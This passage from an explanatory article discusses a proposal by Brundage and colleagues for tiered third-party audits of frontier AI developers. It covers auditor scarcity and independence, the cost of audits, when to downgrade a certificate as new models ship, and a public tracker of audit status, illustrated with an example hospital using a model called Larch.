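Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even the second level would be a large improvement for outsiders, who cannot make that check themselves. In January 2026, they judged that the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

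Finding qualified, independent auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than money. A company that released 30 models a year and bought a first-level audit of each would spend $9–18 million, which is little for a firm of Google's size. But if each audit took three weeks, that one company would keep about two teams busy all year. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them own shares in the companies they would audit. Companies would also normally pay their own auditors, which has caused trouble in other industries, and the paper calls for urgent research into alternatives.

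Automatic downgrading is difficult because, as the paper acknowledges, the field has not agreed on what size of change should require a new certificate. If each new model counted as a material change to a company-wide certificate, three-week reviews could not keep up with Google's autumn pace of one release every 12 days, and the certificate would be permanently downgraded. Auditors can avoid this by certifying company procedures and individual models separately. A new model would then start as unassessed, and its predecessor, which many customers might still be using, would keep its certificate.

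Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body and updated after material changes, that would show each company's policies, lead auditor and latest conclusions. If the tracker listed each version of Larch separately, the hospital could look up larch-0512 in August and see that nobody had tested it.
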